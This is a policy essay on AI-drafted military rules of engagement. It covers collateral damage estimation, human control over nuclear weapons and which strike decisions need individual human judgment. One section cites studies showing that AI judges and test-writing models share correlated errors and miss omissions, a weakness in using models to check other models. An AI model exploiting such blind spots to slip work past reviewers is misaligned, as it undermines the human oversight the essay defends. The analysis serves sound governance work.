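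Suppose an AI drafts rules for a general that let units strike a truck-mounted launcher near homes if they expect no more than three civilian deaths, and let the strike proceed unless headquarters objects within five minutes. The general might argue about whether three should be two. Nothing in the draft prompts the general to ask whether the unit should first wait for the truck to move, or whether silence from headquarters should count as approval. The general can change the draft on both points, but only after noticing that there are choices to make.

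An experiment on political writing suggests how readily people accept a draft. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions. An AI model then drafted a paragraph for each opinion from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or full text. The researchers told the writers to edit the draft until it reflected their opinion.

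Writers edited 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI paragraphs to their own 63% of the time. About 10,000 readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such distortions did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI drafts.

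Officers may read a draft rule more carefully than volunteers read a paragraph about healthcare policy. The low editing rate may also partly reflect good drafts, since about half of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better. But the extra confidence is a concern in military documents, because a commander may assume from a firmly worded draft that the staff is sure of it.

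Drafts can also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), some of the 1,506 participants wrote with an assistant set to favor one side of an argument, and this affected their own views. Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analyzed 1,291 sessions of writing with AI and interviewed 19 participants. They spent much of their effort judging the AI's suggestions instead of forming their own ideas. They did not notice its influence and felt fully in control, because they could always edit the text. A general who can rewrite any line of an AI's draft might also feel in control and miss its influence.

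Omissions are the hardest errors to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that a reviewer can check a false citation against the record, but can find a missing authority only by redoing the work. Someone who reviews every line of a draft rule will therefore probably catch an invented source, but could easily miss that the rule lacks an exception for trucks near a hospital.

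In a 2025 study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted, and did about as badly with omissions as with other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which cites that study, found that AI reviewers of clinical notes were bad at noticing omissions in particular. None of the five kinds of remedy it tested, including changing the instructions and taking several votes, made detection good enough to use. So asking another model what a draft has left out may not help much.

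### When models make the same mistakes

One model might draft the definition of a rocket launcher, help engineers write the targeting software and help testers plan the trials. If the model fails to account for trucks carrying steel beams, the definition, the software and the trials could all contain the same error, so the trials might not reveal it.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this problem in ordinary software. A second AI agent writes a more independent test only if it does not pick up the first agent's misunderstandings, for example by reading its code or reasoning. Even then, two agents running on the same model may make some of the same mistakes.

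*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers and measured how often they err together, using a correlation that is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. Different models had an average correlation of 0.24 in one set. Two judges built from the same base model by the same procedure, differing only in random seed, had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39.

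Suppose the model that drafts a rule and the model that designs its test each overlook a particular exception with probability p. The chance that both overlook it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10%, the results are:

| The two models | ρ | Chance that both miss the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% |
| Different models | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| Same base model, different seeds | 0.36–0.39 | 4.2–4.5% |
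| Always err together | 1 | 10% |

The correlations come from judging answers, so the figures for military rules could be quite different. But in the middle two rows, a staff that assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of three or four.

Adding more models soon stops improving the combined estimate much. When n models each give an estimate, and their errors have correlation ρ, the average is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different small models making rough numerical estimates, so averaging thirty answers was about as reliable as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Larger models are not necessarily more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models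 tended to have more correlated errors.

A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Buying models from different companies only partly solves the problem of shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that several AI coding agents wrote for the same task. It found 81 pairs of programs in different languages that failed in exactly the same cases, although many other pairs failed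 differently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how correlated the models' errors are, and doing so again whenever a model changes. It adds that even a varied group of models cannot question a specification given to it by someone else.

A model that sees faulty code may write a test that treats the fault as correct behavior, according to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026). In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), corrected test suites caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had descriptions of the intended behavior and inputs that triggered the faults. Newer models may do better, and neither study tested weapons. Still, the results are a reason not to let a model base its tests of a rule on its own draft of that rule.

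### The case for AI drafts

The best argument for AI drafting is that people have time to review a rule before they use it. An officer may have ten minutes to approve a strike, but lawyers and commanders can spend three weeks on a rule, try it in an exercise and send it back. If AI saves a test engineer 18 hours of drafting, the engineer can spend those hours looking for missing cases.

They may not, because armed forces adopt these tools largely to move faster. The Army has begun replacing its years-long process for updating drone doctrine with rapid revisions based on soldiers' experience, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'*. Rapid revisions make sense when drones change every few months, but they may leave reviewers less time with each version.

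Documents written entirely by people are often flawed too. *AI-Driven Support For Military Training Documentation Design* (Przeperski, Pyśk and colleagues, 2026) describes military documents as often dense and easy to misread under time pressure. Bader answers the complaint that AI is "only 80 percent correct" by noting that the same is true of most human first drafts. Staffs also copy old text, so a captain who adapts last year's order may repeat its omissions. A model that compares the order with current doctrine might find a contradiction the captain missed.

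Models can also help people find missing cases, even when a vote among them gives the wrong answer. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. If a staff asked several models to apply a draft rule to the same case, a lone dissenting answer could show people that the case needs a closer look. Checking dissenting answers would take more work than counting votes, and it would not reveal an error that every model shared.

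Defenders can fairly add that generals have always signed rules that others drafted, and that officers who attended the same staff college may share blind spots too. Nobody appears to have measured whether human drafters' errors are more or less correlated than those of AI models. But a general can ask the major who drafted a rule why it has no exception for trucks near a hospital, and the major may remember considering one. If many headquarters use the same model, they may also lose some of the variety that different staffs now provide. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that people then find it harder to recognize what the shared models miss.

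### Making approval of a rule substantive

People should write down the aims of a rule before AI drafts it. For a rule on striking truck-mounted launchers near homes, a commander might write that units should normally wait for the truck to move, and should accept civilian deaths only if the crew is about to fire. Reviewers could then check whether the draft serves those aims, as well as whether it reads well. A model seems to distort less when the person has written more first. Röttger and colleagues found an average distortion of about 10 points when the model worked from a rating or bullet points, but 4.8 when it rewrote the person's full paragraph. For the most important provisions, people should probably write the first draft themselves and use AI to edit it.

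They should also decide some cases before they see the draft. A commander, a lawyer and someone who knows the town could each decide what a unit should do in 20 situations, such as finding a launcher beside a clinic or one whose crew is waving a cloth. They could then apply the draft to the same situations and investigate every difference. Because they have redone some of the drafter's work, they can find omissions that they would miss by only reading the draft.

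Twenty randomly chosen cases may be too few. If an omission matters in 2% of cases, a sample of 20 has only about a one-in-three chance of including such a case, and it would take about 150 cases to raise that chance to 95%. The staff should therefore deliberately choose awkward cases, including some from past mistakes. They should not rely on the drafting model to suggest them, because it may leave out the same situations again.

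People who had no part in the drafting should write the tests, working from the commander's aims and without seeing the draft or the model's reasons for it. They can use AI for routine work such as formatting, but they should choose what to measure and what counts as a failure. If a force wants a model to design tests, it should first measure how often that model and the drafting model make the same mistakes on cases that people have already decided.

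A record of changes would help others judge how carefully people reviewed a rule. It should include the first AI draft, the model version and its instructions, and who changed each provision and why. A draft that people left untouched may have been good, so the record should also include their decisions on the worked cases. If someone finds that an AI-drafted rule does not cover trucks near hospitals, the force can use these records to find other rules drafted by the same model and check them for the same omission.

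## Which decisions must remain individual and substantive?

Even a carefully drafted and tested rule will cover some cases that the people who wrote it would have wanted to review themselves. Armed forces handle some of these cases by requiring more senior commanders to approve certain strikes.

### What armed forces already reserve

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, quoted by The Cipher Brief, describes lists of sensitive objects that require higher-level approval before an attack, and procedures for referring strikes up the chain of command when they pose a greater risk to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction to all American commands, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), describes both much more fully. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a newer edition from July 2024, so some details may have changed.

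Under the 2015 instruction, each regional command keeps a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. A school can become a lawful target if the enemy stores weapons in it, but normally only the regional commander or a designated representative may change its status. There are exceptions for troops taking fire from the building, and for urgent strikes when intelligence confirms the military use.

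A separate list covers restricted targets, which a force may lawfully attack, but only in certain ways or with certain approvals. For example, a commander might forbid bombing a telephone exchange because intelligence officers are listening to the calls. Some sensitive targets may need approval from the defense secretary and the president, no matter how well planners have limited the harm to civilians.

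A reserved decision protects a building only if people know what it is. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases they checked did not show the embassy at its current address. The 2015 instruction includes rules that guard against such mistakes. Staff must assume that a school or clinic on a military base is still in civilian use unless they confirm otherwise, and should use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days with a waiver. If those rules were still in force in 2026, staff who followed them at Minab would probably have seen the playground.

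Governments can also lower the level of approval a strike requires. In 2016, the coalition fighting the Islamic State let its theater commander or deputy accept a risk to civilians that previously only the head of Central Command could accept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. In early 2025, the Trump administration relaxed the approval rules for strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields and widened the range of people commanders could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Commanders then needed less case-by-case approval from Washington, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

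The usual reason for delegating is speed. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) points out that a fleeting target can disappear in the time it takes to ask a superior. General Alex Grynkewich said that the looser rules of 2025 had allowed a faster tempo, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US*. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), however, accuses the Pentagon of deliberately weakening protections for civilians, partly by removing senior military lawyers. Because of these changes, existing practice is a useful guide to what commanders can manage but a poor guide to which decisions they should not delegate.

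### How collateral damage estimation works

Collateral damage estimation combines an advance rule with an individual decision. Before a strike, the staff has to answer five questions:

- Has someone positively identified the target?
- Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
- Could a different weapon or method spare them and still achieve the mission?
- If not, how many civilians is the strike likely to kill or injure?
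- Would that harm be excessive, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

Specialists do much of the work beforehand by publishing tables that give each weapon a radius, based on tests, combat observations and computer models. For the first three of the method's five levels of analysis, the radius is the distance at which a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. An analyst draws a circle of that radius around the target and looks for homes, clinics and other protected objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst tries a smaller bomb, or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, and draws a smaller circle.

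Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is a rocket workshop with a house 60 meters away. The house is within the 150-meter effects radius of a large bomb but outside the 40-meter radius of a smaller one with a delayed fuse. If only the large bomb can break through the workshop's roof, the analyst has to estimate casualties. Population tables suggest that eight people are in the house at night, and the analyst expects four of them to be killed or hurt. If the rules of engagement let the local commander accept no more than three casualties, the decision goes to someone more senior.

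The limit determines who decides, but it does not make a strike lawful. Somebody still has to find out whether the workshop is in use and compare the expected harm with what destroying it would achieve. The instruction calls estimates "perishable" and warns commanders not to treat them as exact. The method does not account for cars and pedestrians that pass unpredictably, weapon malfunctions, or secondary explosions. According to the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, which a more accurate radius would not prevent.

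A strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how much an estimate can miss. An American aircraft dropped one bomb on two snipers in a building. The bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted there, killing more than 100 civilians. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. According to the investigating officer, whose findings Defense Daily reports, the officer who approved the strike did not know so many people were inside and would have refused it if he had.

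The Pentagon said it dropped numerical casualty limits in 2018 because it had found them neither effective nor useful. Peter Gersten, a retired officer who helped run the air war against the Islamic State, told Defense Daily that whenever he asked to exceed the limit, his superiors agreed "100 times out of 100". That suggests the senior review added little, though having to wake a general may have discouraged weaker requests. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less civilian harm.

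Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, questioned the estimates themselves because the military did not compare them with the number of people who died. A limit is more useful if the force makes that comparison and if the senior commander learns something the junior one did not know.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have made their clearest promises of human control about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser said this was the first such statement by the two countries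 (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reports that an official Chinese summary included the same point.

The three allies' pledge is broader because it covers the information behind the decision. A president could make the final choice alone and still depend entirely on what software reports. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information and speed up a crisis.

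A person can sometimes improve a decision substantially in a few minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. His judgment drew on a fact about American strategy that the satellites could not detect.

None of these pledges is legally binding. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, proposals for human control over nuclear command had unusually broad support at first, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). Negotiators later dropped the language on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed, InDepthNews reports. The conference then ended without agreeing on an outcome document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid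 Rising Nuclear Risks*.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold each other to the principle. According to the association, the U.S. Senate committee's proposed ban on AI launch decisions would not cover nuclear targeting, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

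Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A familiar argument of this kind is that an enemy has less reason to kill a country's leaders if retaliation would follow anyway. But a system that nobody can stop would also retaliate after a false alarm. Britain gets some of the same deterrent effect with sealed letters in which each prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. The prime minister decides in advance, without knowing who will attack or why, but people on the submarine still have to confirm that the government is gone and carry out the order.

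### Reasons to decide case by case

A decision should be individual if a fact that could reverse it may change before the weapon takes effect, and if people can reasonably foresee that change and have some means of detecting it. For example, a crew with a camera can check the road for a bus. Without the limits on foresight and detection, the rule would be less workable because it would require a fresh look at everything, since even a tank might have a prisoner inside and nobody can check every tank for one.

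Testers can measure how often software is wrong about whether a truck is a rocket launcher, because that question calls only for classification and has a right answer. Deciding whether destroying the launcher is worth two lives is a value judgment, and whoever makes it should have to defend it. Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that using AI for value judgments could separate legal from moral responsibility.

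The distinction between the two isn't sharp, though. A general who sets a casualty limit has put part of a value judgment into a rule. That is reasonable as long as the rule only forbids strikes and someone still weighs each strike it allows.

A person's status can change within seconds, which is another reason to require a human decision for each strike. However, if software came to recognize surrender better than soldiers do, insisting on the soldier's judgment could get people killed. An army could keep the human decision and still benefit from the software by letting it block a strike but never order one. Nobody would fire if either the soldier or the software identified someone as surrendering, though some enemies who faked surrender would escape.

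Severity and reversibility also matter. Reversibility alone would put every lethal strike in the same class, because death is always irreversible, so it is more useful to ask how much harm one mistake could do before anyone could correct it. If a jammer blinds the wrong radar, the effect usually ends when somebody turns it off. A bomb on a chemical plant could poison a district, and the American instruction requires a separate estimate of casualties from the toxic cloud before such a strike. But holding fire can also be irreversible, for example if a missile then sinks a ship.

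Novelty matters because designers, testers and commanders can't have exercised judgment in advance about a situation they never considered. Both the weapon and its operator may fail to detect that a situation is new, but a force can look for signs that are easier to spot, such as the first use of a weapon in a region, the first days after an update, or an implausible number. If the staff expected a drone to find about ten launchers and it reports sixty, the drone should stop and request a human decision, even if its software assigns high confidence to each one.

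Some strikes are dangerous because of how another government might respond, and a weapon's sensors cannot detect that. In November 2015, Turkish fighter pilots shot down a Russian bomber that Türkiye said had been in its airspace for 17 seconds. The pilots were applying rules of engagement that the Turkish government had announced in 2012. Russia imposed sanctions and did not attack, but the people who wrote the rules could not have known how it would respond.

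Almost any strike might escalate in theory, but if political leaders had to approve every one, they would soon approve most without reviewing them. The group of strikes that requires their approval should be small and easy for a junior officer to recognize. It could include strikes on the forces of a country not yet in the war and on anything connected with nuclear weapons. The American instruction already treats a strike as sensitive if planners cannot keep its effects from crossing a border.

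Finally, a person must have enough time and be able to learn or weigh something that could change the result. Having a few minutes does not guarantee this. In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from an airport that served both civilian and military flights. The captain had only a few minutes to decide whether to fire. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, although the ship's system showed it climbing, and the captain ordered missiles fired. The aircraft was an airliner, and all 290 people aboard died.

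Commanders may claim to have no time whenever checking is inconvenient, so a shortage of time should excuse skipping a check only if the enemy caused it. A force that has chosen to strike 1,000 targets in a day should not be able to use its own schedule as an excuse.

### When the reasons conflict

A lack of time makes an individual decision harder to arrange but no less necessary. Commanders should therefore not treat time pressure as offsetting any of the reasons for requiring one.

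When other considerations conflict, commanders should start with the law. If it requires them to verify a target and they can feasibly do so, they may not skip verification to save time. Beyond that, they can compare the harm a check would prevent with the harm the delay would allow. Suppose 2% of proposed strikes on launchers are mistaken, and a reviewer with 15 minutes catches half of the mistakes. In 100 proposed strikes, the reviewer prevents one wrongful attack on average. If the wait also lets ten launchers escape, a senior commander should decide openly, before the campaign, whether the review is still justified. That depends on what the enemy would do with those launchers.

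The figures are very different for missile defense. If one target in 10,000 is mistaken and a hurried operator would catch one mistake in ten, requiring approval would prevent one wrongful shot for every 100,000 targets, and the delay could let a missile sink the ship. A check that almost never finds a mistake can still be justified when the stakes are very high. An automatic nuclear response with a one-in-a-million chance each day of acting on a false alarm would be too dangerous, because the mistake could kill millions of people.

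When a commander still cannot tell, waiting is usually better, because a force can often attack the same target the next day. The main exception is defense against an attack already under way.

### Eight decisions

In the table's last column, "law" means a legal rule requires the result, and "practice" means some governments or armed forces already work this way. "Argument" means the result follows from the reasons above, though neither law nor settled practice requires it.

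| Decision | What people may settle in advance | What someone must decide individually | Who decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | The speeds and headings that trigger the gun, and where it may not fire | When to switch automatic fire on and off | The ship's captain | Practice |
| Hunting military radars at sea | The types of radar, and the longest and widest search | Whether this search is acceptable, after a fresh check of the ships in the area | The commander who launches the weapon | Law for judging the search; argument for a fresh check every time |
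| Striking a dual-use building | How to estimate harm, and which commander must approve | What the building does now, who is inside, and whether the harm would be excessive | The commander whom the rules name for that level of harm | Law for the assessment; practice for the level |
| Attacking a person in a town | Which groups are lawful targets, and what evidence an attacker needs | Whether this person is a lawful target now, and whether to hold fire anyway | Someone watching the person, with authority to refuse | Law for checking status; argument for requiring a watcher |
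| Extending a weapon's search time | The maximum total time | Whether the facts behind the first authorization still hold | Whoever set the limit, or someone senior to them | Argument |
| Loosening rules of engagement | Who may ask for a change, and the legal limits on it | Whether this change is justified, after trying it on difficult cases | The authority that issued the rules, with legal advice | Practice for who decides; argument for the trial cases |
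| Opening hostilities | Contingency plans, and narrow rules for self-defense | Whether to use force against this opponent now | The political leaders whom national law authorizes | Law for who decides; argument for keeping self-defense rules narrow |
| Nuclear release | Plans, safeguards, and uses that leaders rule out | Every order to use a nuclear weapon | The head of state or government | Practice and non-binding pledges; argument for enough time |

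An autonomous weapon that hunts radars at sea could strike a neutral country's warship and bring that country into the war, because manufacturers sell the same radar to several navies. This risk arises in what looks like the easiest case for advance judgment after missile defense, where even Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work. A recent check of which ships are in the area would greatly reduce the risk.

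A dual-use building serves both the military and civilians, as many power stations and telephone exchanges do. The American instruction requires a casualty estimate for every such target and counts the civilians inside as civilian casualties, even though the building is a lawful target. The rules can also specify who approves the strike, but they cannot determine in advance whether the army still uses the building or whether the night shift has gone home.

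Loosening one rule of engagement can affect thousands of strikes, though it may not feel like a decision to use force because nobody has chosen a target yet. According to Just Security, American commanders can request "supplemental measures" that permit certain weapons or tactics, and superiors may delegate these permissions down the chain of command. Whoever grants such a measure should see which earlier strikes it would have changed, because this review might show that a harmless-sounding request for more flexibility would have allowed five strikes that commanders had rightly refused.

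National law usually determines who may take a country to war, although leaders often dispute its limits. The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have ordered many attacks without a declaration. Self-defense rules are an exception, because a crew under fire cannot wait for a cabinet decision, and that exception could become very large. An uncrewed patrol boat has no crew to protect, so in peacetime a navy could reasonably forbid it to shoot at people and accept the risk of losing the boat.

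### When there is no time

Sometimes a decision ought to be made individually, but there is no time to do so. Suppose a warship is passing through a crowded strait when a small boat turns toward it at 20 meters a second. The people aboard may be fishermen in a hurry or attackers with explosives. In 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat killed 17 sailors on the American destroyer *Cole*, so the captain cannot ignore the approaching boat. If the crew first notices it at 500 meters, they have 25 seconds before it reaches the ship.

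Redesigning the operation should usually come first, because it can give the crew the time it lacks to decide. If lookouts or an uncrewed boat identify an approaching vessel at three kilometers, the crew has 150 seconds to call it by radio, fire a flare and watch how it responds. If the vessel turns away, the captain doesn't need to use force, and if it keeps coming, the captain has better evidence for the decision.

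Air campaigns can gain time in a similar way. *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (Huntley, 2022) distinguishes deliberate strikes, which staffs may plan for weeks or months, from dynamic ones, which they may plan within minutes. Huntley, a former Navy lawyer, writes that the vast majority of American targeting over the previous 20 years was dynamic, and that studies found such strikes more prone to mistakes that kill civilians. A commander with only ten minutes to decide can use that time much better if intelligence staff have already studied where civilians live and travel.

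The most important redesign would be in nuclear forces. A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and a president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch before it arrived. The Arms Control Association recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, which is one way to provide the "operational safeguards" for human launch authority that its *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so a president could wait to be certain that an attack had happened. Defenders of a prompt launch point out that the country might lose its land-based missiles and its means of sending orders if the president waited. Those are serious losses, but launching hundreds of warheads because of a false alarm would be far worse.

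If redesign does not create enough time, the force should restrict the weapon's use. The ship could reserve its automatic gun for missiles and keep boats out of its target profile, or pass through the strait when there is less traffic. Restriction is most reasonable when the force is choosing to attack. If nobody can check whether a man walking through a town is a fighter, the army can leave him alone that night. It may lose a real target, and commanders should treat that loss as part of operating among civilians.

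Accepting the risk is defensible mainly when waiting would probably kill people and a mistake would harm few. A captain facing a salvo of missiles in open water meets that test, but one beneath a busy air route may not. Someone senior who knows the weapon's error rate should approve the exception beforehand. The weapon should stop when the immediate threat has passed.

Exceptions meant for urgent cases also get used for cases that are not urgent. American self-defense strikes often need no formal collateral damage estimate, though the legal duties still apply. Troops on the ground may make a quicker, rougher estimate instead. Huntley describes a New York Times accusation that special operations personnel deliberately labeled strikes as self-defense to avoid the normal process. He also cautions that a large number of such strikes is not automatically suspicious, because an enemy that hides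 among civilians leaves little time for planning. A force could review each use of the exception afterward to see whether anyone could have started the checks earlier. If that was often possible, its commanders should change how they plan operations before they approve the exception again.
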